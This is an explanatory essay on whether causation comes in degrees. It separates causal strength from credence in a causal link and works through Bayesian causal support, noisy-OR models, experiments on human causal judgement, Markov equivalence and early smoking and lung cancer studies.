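# Is Causation a Matter of Degree? Probability, Evidence and the Strength of Causes

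## What can come in degrees when one thing is said to cause another?

Causation is the relation between a cause and its effect, such as between a spark and a fire, or between smoking and lung cancer. Philosophers ask what this relation consists in, while statisticians and psychologists mostly ask how people find out that it holds. The cognitive scientists Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) note in *Structure and strength in causal induction* that statistical methods for judging whether two things go together appeared only at the end of the nineteenth century. By then, physics, chemistry and medicine had already found many causes without them.

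Most philosophical work has treated causation as all-or-nothing. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, traces this view to Aristotle and remarks that philosophers have written a lot about when one thing counts as a cause of another, but rather little about how strong the relationship is. In everyday talk, however, people say that late coffee "probably" keeps them awake, that it "hardly" affects them, or that it was "the main reason" for a bad night. These phrases put causation on different scales.

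### Three questions inside one

Suppose someone wonders how much coffee causes her bad sleep. She may want to know whether there is a causal link at all. On the usual view, the claim "coffee disturbs my sleep" is either true or false, however unsure she is about it. Or she may take the link for granted and want to know its causal strength, meaning how much difference coffee makes, such as whether she loses ten minutes of sleep or three hours. Or she may be asking how confident she can be when her only evidence is a few weeks of nights she half remembers. Philosophers call this confidence credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability.

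The strength of a cause can differ greatly from our credence that it is a cause. Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite a figure from the psychologist David Shanks, on which smoking raises the probability of lung cancer by about 0.00083, or less than one extra case per thousand smokers. Yet, as Shanks pointed out, nobody would deny that the relationship is important.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum do not give the period that Shanks's figure covers, but it is about the right size for a single year. *Lung Cancer and Other Causes of Death in Relation to Smoking* (Doll and Hill, 1956) followed some 40,000 British doctors and found that lung cancer killed about 7 in 100,000 non-smokers a year and 86 in 100,000 moderate smokers, a difference of 0.00079. The difference is much larger over a lifetime. *The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers* (Crispo, Brennan and colleagues, 2004)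 estimated that a German man who keeps smoking has a 14.3 per cent risk of lung cancer by the age of 75, against 0.6 per cent for a man who never smoked. That difference is nearly 0.14, more than 150 times Shanks's figure. The effect can also be measured as a ratio. *Relationship of tobacco smoking to cause-specific mortality* (Joshy, Soga and colleagues, 2025) found that current smokers among 178,169 Australians aged 45 and over died of lung cancer at about 18 times the rate of people who had never smoked. The strength of a cause therefore depends on the measure and the time span chosen, but that choice does not affect whether smoking causes lung cancer, or how sure anyone should be that it does.

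Conversely, a large difference can rest on weak evidence. Suppose a researcher gives a drug to four sick mice and two recover, while none of four untreated mice do. The recovery rate is 0.5 with the drug and 0 without it, a difference about 600 times the smoking figure. But this could easily be luck. If the drug is useless and two of the eight mice were going to recover anyway, a random split puts both of them in the treated group 6 times in 28, or about 21 per cent of the time. If ten of twenty treated mice recover and none of twenty untreated mice do, the difference is still 0.5, but luck would produce that split only about once in 4,600 tries. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compare the same proportions, and their measure of evidence for a link, which they call causal support, grows with the number of observations while the apparent strength stays the same.

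Researchers separate confidence that something is a cause from the strength of that cause whenever they report a statistical test beside an effect size. Ordinary judgement blurs the two. In *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment*, O'Neill and colleagues (2022) found that when people rated causes on a continuous scale, most ratings were categorical, with some in between. People gave in-between ratings when they were unsure whether something was a cause, and also when they thought it was a weak one. A rating of 50 out of 100 is therefore ambiguous, but the people giving it need not be confused. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) point out in *Degrees of Token Causality* that in one of the experiments, where businesses contaminated their surroundings by dumping waste, adding more culprits lowered the rating for each without lowering anybody's confidence. Some participants were 100 per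 cent confident that something was a weak cause, while others doubted that something was a cause but thought that, if it was, it was a major one.

### The basic concepts

In deduction, the premises guarantee the conclusion. If every ticket in the drawer is for Saturday's concert, and this ticket came from the drawer, then it is for Saturday. Induction goes beyond its premises, so they can all be true and the conclusion still false. Griffiths and Tenenbaum open with the example of James Currie, an eighteenth-century ship's surgeon who doused seven fever patients with cold water during an outbreak. All seven recovered, and he went on to treat hundreds more the same way. His observations may have been accurate and the water useless. Nearly all beliefs about causes rest on induction, which is why a discussion of causation has to include credence.

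A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, and the order of the two matters. The probability that the street is wet given that it has rained is close to 1, but the probability that it has rained given that the street is wet is lower, since someone may have washed the pavement. In Currie's outbreak, sixteen people fell ill and two died. Assuming that only seven of them were doused with water, the probability of recovery was 7 out of 7 given dousing and 7 out of 9, or about 0.78, given no dousing.

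Credence follows the same arithmetic as other probabilities. Someone who is 0.7 sure that it will rain tomorrow must be 0.3 sure that it will not. Many philosophers treat credence as a guide to action, so 0.7 might be enough to make her pack an umbrella but not cancel a wedding.

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to change a credence when new evidence comes in. The credence held beforehand (the prior) rises if the evidence was more probable on the hypothesis than on its rival, and it rises more the greater the ratio between the two probabilities (the Bayes factor). The result is the posterior. Currie's seven recoveries show how modest the change can be. If the water did nothing, and two of the sixteen were going to die whatever he did, the chance that both deaths fell outside his seven patients was 36 in 120, or 0.3. If the water was a certain cure, the chance was 1. The Bayes factor is therefore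 about 3.3, and it would be smaller for a cure that worked only some of the time. Someone who began undecided, at 0.5, between a certain cure and a useless one should move to about 0.77, while a sceptic who began at 0.1 should move to 0.27.

That calculation is based on the assumption that nothing else set Currie's seven patients apart. They may have been younger than the other patients or had milder cases. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, and so makes them correlate. In Sprenger's example, hot, sunny weather increases both ice cream sales and visits to swimming pools, so the two correlate even though ice cream does not send people to the pool.

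A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The graph for this example has one arrow from the weather to ice cream sales and another from the weather to pool visits, with no arrow between sales and visits. Graphs help keep the three questions separate. A causal link exists if its arrow belongs in the graph. The link's strength is a number assigned to the arrow once the arrow is there. A reasoner assigns credence to the graph as a whole, and might give 0.8 to the graph with the arrow and 0.2 to the graph without it.

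A strength of zero does not always mean that an arrow is missing, though treating the two as the same usually does no harm. A drug could raise a patient's blood pressure by one route and lower it by another, with the two effects cancelling. Sprenger's measure of strength adds all the routes together, so it would give the drug a strength of zero although both routes are real.

An intervention is an outside change that sets the value of a supposed cause, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Sprenger imagines closing the pool for renovation. The number of visitors is now zero whatever the weather, so it is no longer correlated with the temperature or with ice cream sales. We are then no longer tempted to infer that pool visits cause ice cream sales. If pool visits did cause them, closing the pool would have reduced sales.

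Finally, causal claims can be about kinds of thing or particular events. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a claim of type causation because it concerns drowsy driving in general. "The drought caused the famine" is a claim of token causation because it concerns one drought and one famine. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022). "How much?" means something different for each. For types, it normally means how much more often the effect happens when the cause is present. A famine that has already happened has no frequency, so for tokens the question is how much the drought contributed compared with, say, a war and a failed grain policy.

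### Where philosophers disagree

Nobody disputes that credence has degrees. The dispute is over whether causation has them too.

On the traditional view, causation does not come in degrees. As Griffiths and Tenenbaum write, "either a relationship exists or it does not", so a weak cause is as much a cause as a strong one. Sartorio's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees* defends this view for particular events, against theorists of war who make a person's liability to attack depend on how much she contributed to an unjust threat.

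Others hold that causation itself is graded, a thesis Demirtas (2022) defends in *Causation comes in degrees*. Illari and colleagues are more cautious. They take no position on the metaphysics, but they think that people reason about token causes in degrees and that scientists who face dozens of contributing factors need to. Much of the dispute is about token causation, since several of those who reject degrees of token causation accept that one type of cause can be stronger than another.

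Another position makes causation depend on belief. It holds that a causal claim is true when an ideally informed and rational reasoner would believe it, and that there is no further fact in the world for that belief to match. This is more radical than the idea that causation is nothing over and above its instances, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to perhaps a majority of the philosophers who have asked what causation is. It is more radical because instances exist whether or not anyone forms beliefs about them.

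### Why a credence of 0.7 is not a strength of 70 per cent

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.7 that a new tablet relieves migraine. The 0.7 is her confidence that the tablet has any such effect, and it doesn't follow that the tablet is 70 per cent effective or 70 per cent of a cause. She may also think that, if the tablet works, it will bring relief to 10 patients in every 100 who would otherwise have gone without. The strength she has in mind is then 0.1.

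A doctor might have a credence of 0.7 that a new migraine tablet helps 10 patients in 100, and 0.3 that it helps none, while an older tablet is known to help 7 in 100. She should expect seven extra recoveries from giving either tablet to 100 people, because 0.7 times 10 is 7. The two tablets are therefore equally good for that one decision, which probably explains some of the confusion between credence and causal strength. If she then runs a very large trial, the older tablet will again help about 7 in 100, but the new one will help either about 10 in 100 or none, and almost certainly not 7. The trial will move her credence in the new tablet close to 1 or close to 0 without changing the tablet's effect on migraines.

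Credence and causal strength also vary with different things. Another doctor who has read fewer trials might reasonably have a credence of 0.4 in the same claim, but it would be odd to conclude that the tablet is weaker for his patients. Causal strength varies with the population and the comparison. In Sprenger's example, drinking two or three pints of beer a day is less likely to cause obesity in an active athlete than in an inactive person, and the strength of the effect also depends on whether we compare three pints with two or five with none. A researcher could be certain about all these effects even though their strengths differ.

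We can also have credences about strength, and careful researchers usually do. After the trial with four treated mice, a sensible person would spread her credence over a wide range of strengths, from almost nothing to very large, and give substantial credence to the drug doing nothing. If 25 of fifty treated mice recover and none of fifty untreated mice do, she should concentrate her credence near 0.5. The best single estimate of the strength is the same in both cases, but she should be more confident in it after the larger trial.

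## How does evidence change the probability that a causal link exists?

James Currie's seven recoveries gave a Bayes factor of about 3.3 only because the comparison was between "the water does nothing" and "the water is a certain cure". Most people who suspect a causal link think that a treatment may do some good, without knowing how much. That is too vague to determine how probable seven recoveries out of seven would be. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore average this probability over all the strengths that the cause might have, and use the average in Bayes' rule.

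The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so a credence of 0.8 in a link, with 0.2 left for no link, makes odds of 4 to 1. In this form Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Someone who thinks a causal link has a 1 in 100 chance of existing has prior odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 multiplies those odds by 10, giving 10 to 99, or a credence of about 9 per cent. Causal support is the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor. It is positive when the evidence favours a link, negative when it favours no link, and zero when it favours neither.

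### Averaging over unknown strengths

Griffiths and Tenenbaum compare two causal graphs. Both include a background cause, which is always present and stands for everything else that can produce the effect. In Graph 0 the only arrow runs from the background to the effect. Graph 1 has a second arrow, from the candidate cause to the effect. For example, the candidate might be an injection and the effect a certain gene switching on in a mouse. Graph 0 has one unknown, the probability w₀ that the background switches the gene on. Graph 1 adds a second, the probability w₁ that the injection does.

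To combine the two causes, they use a rule called noisy-OR, which gives each cause its own independent chance of producing the effect. An injected mouse escapes the effect only if both causes fail, so the probability that the gene switches on is

1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

If w₀ is 0.1 and w₁ is 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. When both strengths are 1, the rule becomes the ordinary logical "or", hence the name. It applies only to candidates that cannot prevent the effect. For a candidate that might prevent it, Griffiths and Tenenbaum instead set the probability of the effect to w₀(1 − w₁).

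Now suppose that the gene switches on in two of four injected mice and in none of four others. With w₀ at 0.1 and w₁ at 0.5, the chance that the gene stays off in all four uninjected mice is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The chance that it switches on in two particular injected mice and stays off in the other two is 0.55² × 0.45², or 0.061. The probability of the whole result is the product of the two, 0.040. With w₀ at 0.9 instead, the probability is about two in ten million, because the gene would be very unlikely to stay off in all four uninjected mice.

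The true strengths are unknown, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum give equal weight to every value between 0 and 1 (a uniform prior). Averaging over all pairs of strengths gives the result a probability of 0.0073 on Graph 1. Averaging over w₀ alone gives 0.0040 on Graph 0. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a Bayes factor of 1.85.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum estimate the Graph 1 average by drawing 100,000 random pairs of strengths, but in this simple case there is an exact answer. Let each group have n mice, let the effect never occur in the untreated group, and let it occur in k of the treated mice. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways of choosing k things from n. On Graph 0, k of the 2n mice are affected and all have the same chance, and the average is

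1 / [(2n + 1) C(2n,k)]

For Graph 1, let u be the chance that an untreated mouse escapes the effect and t the chance that a treated one does. The noisy-OR rule makes t equal to u(1 − w₁), so t can lie anywhere between 0 and u. The result has probability uⁿ(1 − t)ᵏtⁿ⁻ᵏ, and integrating over u and w₁ gives

(1/n) × [1 / ((n + 1) C(n,k)) − 1 / ((2n + 1) C(2n,k))]

The Bayes factor is the Graph 1 average divided by the Graph 0 average:

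(1/n) × [(2n + 1) C(2n,k) / ((n + 1) C(n,k)) − 1]

For two of four mice against none of four, C(8,2) is 28 and C(4,2) is 6. Dividing 9 × 28 by 5 × 6 gives 8.4, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 gives 1.85 again. The same calculation for ten of twenty against none of twenty, with a final division by 20 instead of 4, gives about 448.

| Treated mice affected | Untreated mice affected | Estimated strength | Bayes factor | Causal support | Credence, starting from 1 in 100 |
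|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.6 | 2% |
| 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.5 | 448 | 6.1 | 82% |
| 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.5 | 76 million | 18.1 | over 99.99% |
| 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.2% |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0.048 | −3.0 | 0.05% |
| 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0.020 | −3.9 | 0.02% |

The estimated strength is the same in the first three rows, while the credence goes from 2 per cent to near certainty.

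Averaging also reduces the support for Graph 1, because its extra unknown allows many pairs of strengths that fit the result badly. If we compared only the best-fitting strengths on each graph, two of four against none of four would favour a link by 5.6 to 1, which is more than the average gives. Currie's case shows the same effect. Averaging over every possible strength of the cold-water cure gives a Bayes factor of about 2.6, compared with 3.3 for a certain cure, and raises an undecided person's probability of a link from 0.5 to 0.72.

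Evidence from untreated patients can matter more than further evidence from treated ones. Griffiths and Tenenbaum imagine a doctor who treats a rare illness and sees every patient recover. One recovery gives a Bayes factor of 1.5, three give 2.1 and twenty give only 3.6, since the patients might all have recovered anyway. If twenty randomly chosen patients then take a placebo and none recovers, the factor rises to about 13 billion. They gave 20 people cards showing these four stages and the stage before any evidence, and 15 put the cards in exactly this order.

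### Evidence that there is no link

When the effect never appears in either group, k is zero and the formula reduces to 1/(n + 1). With twenty mice in each group, the factor is 1/21, which lowers an undecided person's probability for a link to about 4.5 per cent. A trial would need 447 mice in each group, all unaffected, to count as heavily against a link as ten of twenty counts in favour of one. So many are needed because a link can be very weak. If the injection works once in a thousand times, twenty injected mice will almost certainly show no effect, just as they would if it never worked.

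The uniform prior also causes trouble when causes are weak. Suppose that 17 of 20,000 smokers die of lung cancer in a year and none of 20,000 non-smokers do, a difference close to the figure from Shanks. If smoking made no difference, the chance that all 17 deaths would fall among the smokers is about 1 in 131,000. Yet the formula gives a Bayes factor of only 13, because a uniform prior puts 99 per cent of its weight on strengths above 0.01, at which we would expect more than 200 deaths among the smokers. If we assumed that both strengths lay below 0.01, and gave equal weight to every value in that range, the factor would be about 1,300. A Bayes factor therefore depends on what strengths the reasoner thought possible as well as on the data, and two careful people could differ about those strengths by a factor of 100.

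Griffiths and Tenenbaum still treat the existence of a link as a yes-or-no matter. In their Graph 0 the cause has a strength of exactly zero, while Graph 1 covers every strength above zero, however small. Comparing the two therefore requires a reasoner to give a strength of exactly zero some prior probability. Someone who thinks that everything affects everything else at least slightly would give Graph 0 a prior of zero, and no amount of evidence could raise its probability.

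### Do people judge this way?

Griffiths and Tenenbaum intended causal support to describe human judgement as well as to set a standard for it. Its two main alternatives estimate causal strength and do not take into account the number of observations. One is the difference between the probability of the effect with the cause and without it. The other is the psychologist Patricia Cheng's causal power, which corrects that difference for cases where the effect would have happened anyway.

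Two sets of experiments were central to the debate between the rival models. In Buehner and Cheng's Experiment 1B, people saw eight cases with the candidate cause and eight without, one at a time, and then judged the relationship. Across 15 combinations of frequencies, the difference correlated with the average judgements at .889, causal power at .881 and causal support at .968. In Lober and Shanks's Experiments 4 to 6, where people read summaries of the data, the correlations were .980 for the difference, .581 for causal power and .994 for causal support. Before computing each correlation, Griffiths and Tenenbaum transformed the model's predictions with a power curve fitted to the data, to allow for people's uneven use of rating scales. They did this for every model, so the comparison is fair, but the correlations are higher than they would be otherwise.

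The more telling evidence comes from cases where the rival measures predict no variation. In some of Buehner and Cheng's conditions, the effect was equally common with and without the cause. Both measures of strength should then be zero, except that causal power is undefined when the effect always occurs. But people's ratings fell as the effect became rarer, and causal support falls in the same way. If all eight mice in both groups are affected, the Bayes factor is about 1.4, because the injection could not have raised the rate any further. If four of eight are affected in both groups, it is about 0.5. If none are, it is 0.11, because the injection could have produced the effect in any of eight mice and did so in none.

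Lober and Shanks's data contain another pattern of this kind. Three of their conditions had the same difference of 0.4: 30 of 30 against 18 of 30, 24 of 30 against 12 of 30, and 12 of 30 against none. People rated the middle one lowest. Causal power cannot explain this, since it falls steadily across the three. The Bayes factors, about 2,650, 77 and 1,060, show the same dip. Lober and Shanks thought the dip should not get much weight, and it did not appear in their Experiments 1 to 3, where people saw the cases one by one. Griffiths and Tenenbaum checked the records of what each person had seen in those experiments. People had made their judgements after blocks of only 10 to 20 cases, and with such small samples causal support has almost no dip either.

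They then looked for the dip themselves. In their Experiment 1, 108 Stanford students rated 14 imaginary studies of chemicals and genes on a scale from 0 to 20. The dip appeared when the difference was 0.40 and when it was 0.07, but not when it was 0.02. The ratings correlated most closely with the ordinary chi-square test (.965), followed by causal support (.952), the simple difference (.943) and causal power (.660). Tenenbaum and Griffiths's *Structure learning in human causal induction* gives early results from 35 students on the same survey, in which chi-square was further ahead of causal support. Experiment 1 is good evidence that people respond to something besides strength, but it doesn't show that they average over strengths in the Bayesian way.

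As that early report also explains, the question is ambiguous. "The probability that the chemical causes the gene to switch on" can mean the chance that it does so in a given mouse, or the chance that the chemical is a cause of the gene's activity at all. In one of the studies, the gene switched on in 7 of 100 injected mice and in none of the uninjected ones. In another, it switched on in 53 of 100 injected mice and 46 of 100 uninjected ones. The difference is 0.07 in both studies, and causal power is higher in the second, but the students' average rating was 8.6 for the first and 4.9 for the second. The Bayes factor for a link is about 2.8 in the first study and 0.4 in the second, so the ratings make sense if the students were judging whether there was a link.

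Varying the sample size tests this directly. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's Experiment 2 used the six results in the table above, along with three others as distractors. Twenty people ranked the studies by how likely it seemed that the chemical caused the effect. Seventeen of them ranked the three results with a strength of 0.5 higher as sample size increased, and 16 ranked the three null results lower as sample size increased. An earlier experiment by Peter White, which used ratings, found no significant effect of the total number of cases, so ranking may have made the difference easier to notice.

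### The assumptions that people bring

Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, kept the two graphs and the noisy-OR rule but dropped the uniform priors. They proposed that people expect causes to be "sparse and strong", meaning that an effect has few causes, each of which usually produces it. For a cause that might produce an effect, their prior gives the highest probability to two cases: the background always produces the effect and the candidate never does, or the reverse. For judgements about whether a link exists, they added a further preference for strong candidates, on the grounds that adding a new cause to the graph needs justification.

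Lu and colleagues tested this on 53 students, who saw rows of frowning and smiling faces standing for patients with and without headaches, and rated how likely it was that a mineral in the patients' medicine caused or relieved the headaches. Quadrupling the number of patients raised the average rating only from 59 to 67 out of 100. The strength of the cause and the frequency of headaches without it affected the ratings far more. The sparse and strong model correlated with the ratings at .92, compared with .70 for causal support. But Lu and colleagues had chosen the size of the model's extra preference for strong candidates to fit these same ratings, whereas causal support has nothing comparable to adjust. That preference alone correlated with the ratings at .90.

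Their next experiment, on 107 students, compared strong causes in small samples with weaker causes in large ones. In the clearest case, all of eight treated patients had headaches and none of eight untreated patients did, and students were on average 85 per cent confident of a link. Average confidence was 76.5 per cent for the two small samples with strong causes and 51.3 per cent for the two large samples with weaker ones. Causal support predicted the opposite order, and its correlation with students' confidence was −.16, compared with .82 for the new model. Four conditions are few for a correlation, but the direction is clear.

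It is less clear that the students were reasoning well. By the formula above, the Bayes factor is about 3,000 for eight of eight against none of eight, and about 5,900 for one of the large samples, 16 of 64 against none of 64. On uniform priors, anyone who started undecided should be more than 99.9 per cent sure of a link in both cases. The students' lower confidence in weak causes may therefore mean that they expect real causes to be strong, as Lu and colleagues think. It may also mean that they let strength affect their judgement of whether there was a link at all, as seems to have happened in the ratings that O'Neill and colleagues collected. These experiments cannot easily separate the two explanations, since a strong enough prior for strong causes would produce the same answers as confusing strength with credence.

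However, people can keep the two apart when the question is precise. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues asked students to imagine 100 DNA strands in which a gene was off, and to estimate in how many of them a protein would turn it on. This question is about strength, and the answers were almost identical for samples of 16 and 64. Causal support correlated with them at only .80, while the two best models of strength reached .98. In an earlier analysis of 114 conditions from 17 experiments, Perales and Shanks found that causal support fitted worst of all the models they tried, but they were treating it as a measure of strength.

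Lu and colleagues defend the prior on the grounds that people have limited mental capacity and do best to learn the strong causes first, not that the world really consists of a few strong causes. They also point out that its influence fades as data accumulate. The prior would be a poor guide for someone studying lung cancer, because it gives a cause as weak as smoking over a single year almost no chance in advance, so the 17 deaths in 20,000 would count against a link. An epidemiologist would have to bring in what she already knew about how rare the disease is.

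Such specific knowledge can outweigh everything else when the evidence is scarce. In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues describe an experiment with a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are put on it. Some four-year-olds first learned that two of the twelve blocks from a box were blickets, and others learned that ten were. They then saw two new blocks, A and B, set off the machine together, and then saw A set it off alone. Suppose that blickets always work and nothing else does. If blickets are rare, the joint success raises the probability that B is a blicket from 2 in 12 to 6 in 11, because at least one of the two must be. Once A works alone, A is enough to explain the joint success, so the Bayes factor for B is 1 and its probability drops back to 2 in 12. If blickets are common, it ends at 10 in 12. The children's judgments followed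 this pattern, and they usually called B a blicket only when blickets were common.

The machine also shows that a few observations can be enough to convince someone that a causal link exists. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which 97 per cent of four-year-olds accepted a block as a blicket after it had set off the machine three times out of three. If a child is sure that only a blicket can set off the machine, one success is enough to make her certain of the link. A headache that goes away after a pill is much weaker evidence because headaches also go away without treatment.

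People's expectations about what would happen without the cause can therefore change their conclusion. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* reports two experiments on data with no real contingency, where people often see a causal link anyway. This illusion was weaker when earlier training had led people to expect the outcome to be common, and stronger when they expected it to be rare. We would expect this from the two graphs. Someone who already thinks that most patients recover can attribute a recovery to background causes, but if she expects few recoveries, each one seems to need another cause.

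### Where the two graphs are not enough

The noisy-OR rule assumes that causes act independently, but real causes often do not. In *How multiple causes combine* (2015), 108 students judged whether various allergy medicines caused headaches. One medicine at first seemed to act on its own, and only 30 students answered "can't tell" about it. That number rose to 68 after later cases showed that its effect in combination with another medicine was not what its effect alone would suggest. In the group where the medicine often caused headaches when taken alone, causal support for a link went up while the students became less sure. Their doubt may have been reasonable, because a medicine whose effect changes when it is taken with others is hard to judge in general, and the causal support model could not represent that. The model in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* partly addresses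 this by treating the rule for combining causes as another unknown, so that each observation changes the credence in both the links and the rule.

Causal support did much better with another pair of medicines in the 2015 experiment. Students first saw only patients who had taken both. Four out of five of these patients had headaches, and nobody had headaches without medicine, so one or both medicines clearly caused headaches. When asked whether one particular medicine did, 88 of the 108 students answered "can't tell", and causal support for that link was close to zero. Most of them changed their minds once they saw patients who had taken that medicine alone. Seeing more patients who took both, however many, would not have helped them tell.

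## Can correlation alone make a causal claim probable?

A bigger sample would not have helped the students who saw only patients taking both medicines, because each new patient was equally probable whichever medicine caused the headaches. A correlation alone has the same problem. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds that 300 of the 500 who drink coffee in the evening sleep badly, compared with 100 of the 500 who do not. Chance would almost never produce so wide a gap, but at least three different causal explanations could account for it.

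Coffee may disturb sleep, raising the chance of a bad night from 0.2 to 0.6. Alternatively, people who sleep badly may drink coffee to get through the evening. Since 300 of the 400 bad sleepers drink it and 200 of the 600 good sleepers do, bad sleep would then raise the chance of drinking coffee from 0.33 to 0.75. A third possibility is that a stressful job leads to both. Suppose half the people have such a job, and that 90 per cent of them drink evening coffee and 65 per cent sleep badly, compared with 10 and 15 per cent of everyone else. If coffee has no effect on sleep, the proportion who drink it and sleep badly is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15) = 0.3, or 300 people in 1,000. The other three combinations also match the table exactly. Surveying a million people would not help anyone choose among these explanations, since all three predict the same proportions.

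### Markov equivalence

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independences, meaning that the same variables are uncorrelated once we hold the same others fixed. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) gives a test for this, due to Verma and Pearl. The graphs must join the same pairs of variables, whichever way the arrows point, and must have the same colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows pointing to it from two causes that are not joined to each other. "Coffee causes bad sleep" and "bad sleep causes coffee drinking" pass this test because both join the same two variables and neither has a collider. The stressful-job graph has an extra variable, so it is not strictly in the same class, but the survey recorded only coffee and sleep, and the graph fits those two variables just as well.

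Recording a third variable may or may not distinguish between causal explanations that fit the same correlation. Ice cream sales and pool visits correlate because of the weather, so the correlation disappears among days of equal temperature. It would also disappear if ice cream sales heated the air and the heat then sent people to the pool. We reject the second explanation because of what we know about weather, and records of sales, visits and temperatures alone could not rule it out.

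Correlations reveal more about causal direction when two variables have a common effect, called a collider. A car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. Across all cars the two faults may be uncorrelated, but among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. If there are no hidden causes, only a graph with arrows from both faults into "won't start" produces this pattern, so here we can infer the direction of the arrows from the correlations.

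*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) explains, however, that even infinite observational data cannot single out one graph within an equivalence class. The Bayes factor between two graphs in the same class is 1, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

### How far observation can take a credence

Suppose a researcher finds a correlation between X and Y, and X came first, so Y did not cause X. Before seeing the data, she gave a credence of 0.5 to X causing Y, 0.3 to a hidden common cause of both, and 0.2 to there being no connection. The correlation is 50 times more likely under either of the first two hypotheses than if there is no connection. She then runs a randomised trial, and its result is 20 times more likely if X causes Y than if it does not.

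| Hypothesis | Prior | Relative probability of the correlation | Credence after the correlation | Relative probability of the trial result | Credence after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.5 | 50 | 0.622 | 20 | 0.970 |
| Common cause | 0.3 | 50 | 0.373 | 1 | 0.029 |
| Coincidence | 0.2 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.0004 |

The correlation nearly eliminates coincidence but leaves the ratio of causation to a common cause at 5 to 3, where it began. A second batch of data as strong as the first would raise the probability that X causes Y only from 0.622 to 0.6249, and no amount of such data would raise it above 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.625. This limit depends entirely on the priors, so a colleague who started with 0.2 for causation and 0.6 for a common cause could never get above 0.25.

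The trial breaks the tie because the researcher tosses a coin to decide who gets X. This is an intervention, so the hidden factor no longer influences X. It may still influence Y, but it will be about equally common in both groups, so the common-cause hypothesis now predicts no difference between the groups except by luck, just as coincidence does. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1958) wrote that randomising the supposed cause excludes reverse causation and common causes "at a blow", because we know that the dice or random numbers determined it. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) makes the general point that interventions can distinguish between causal graphs that observation cannot.

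Luck could still explain a successful trial, so the trial multiplies the odds by 20 but does not settle the matter. Suppose that Y occurs in six of twelve treated people and in none of twelve untreated ones. The noisy-OR formula from the last section, with n = 12 and k = 6, gives (1/12) × [(25 × 134,596) / (13 × 924) − 1], a Bayes factor of about 23. If the trial had instead produced a result 20 times likelier under the rival hypotheses, the researcher's credence would have fallen from 0.62 to about 0.08. If she had skipped the survey and run only the trial, the successful result would have raised her credence from 0.5 to 0.95, so the correlation contributed very little to her final credence.

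### Credence over whole graphs

Researchers now make the same calculation for graphs with many variables. They compute a posterior over the possible graphs, which *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) summarises partly as a probability for each arrow. Many of these methods are designed to give equivalent graphs the same score, a requirement that *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) calls "score equivalence". If the prior also treats those graphs alike, they have equal posterior probabilities, as in *Bayesian causal inference in probit graphical models* (2020).

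*Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (2025) gives a four-variable example in which the data cannot determine the direction of the arrow between the first two variables. As the sample grows, credence about the effect of the first on the second concentrates on two values, one for each direction of the arrow. According to the review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), some consistency theorems likewise guarantee only that credence will concentrate on the right class, and do not specify how it is distributed within that class.

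*Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) disputes that equivalent graphs must score the same. If we expect causes to be related to their effects in simpler ways than effects are to their causes, the data may favour one direction. This can work, but the preference comes from the prior and may be tiny. In the coffee survey, if we give equal weight to every possible frequency of the supposed cause, and of the effect with and without it, the Bayes factor is (501 × 501) / (401 × 601), or about 1.04, in favour of bad sleep causing coffee drinking. Surveying more people in the same proportions would leave it at about 1.04. Stronger assumptions about the form of the relationship can identify the direction outright, as *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) describes, but the conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions.

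Many of these methods also assume that the data include every common cause. When one is missing, a large sample may make the conclusions worse. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) derives a critical correlation, dependent on sample size, beyond which the posterior begins to shift towards wrong causal graphs. A reasoner could then become nearly certain of a causal link that does not exist.

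### Smoking and lung cancer

The 1950s dispute about smoking and lung cancer centred on whether the data left out a common cause of both. Between 1922 and 1947, annual deaths attributed to lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 to 9,287. For *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill sent interviewers to twenty London hospitals to question lung cancer patients and, for each of them, another patient of the same sex and age group. Among the men, 2 of the 649 with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the 649 others. The odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2 among the lung cancer patients and 622 to 27 among the others, an odds ratio of 14. For a rare disease, this is close to the relative risk, which is the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers. According to Thun, in *When truth is unwelcome*, Doll and Hill had expected road tar and motor exhaust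 to be more likely causes. In the United States, Wynder and Graham found that 1.3 per cent of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6 per cent of other hospital patients of similar age.

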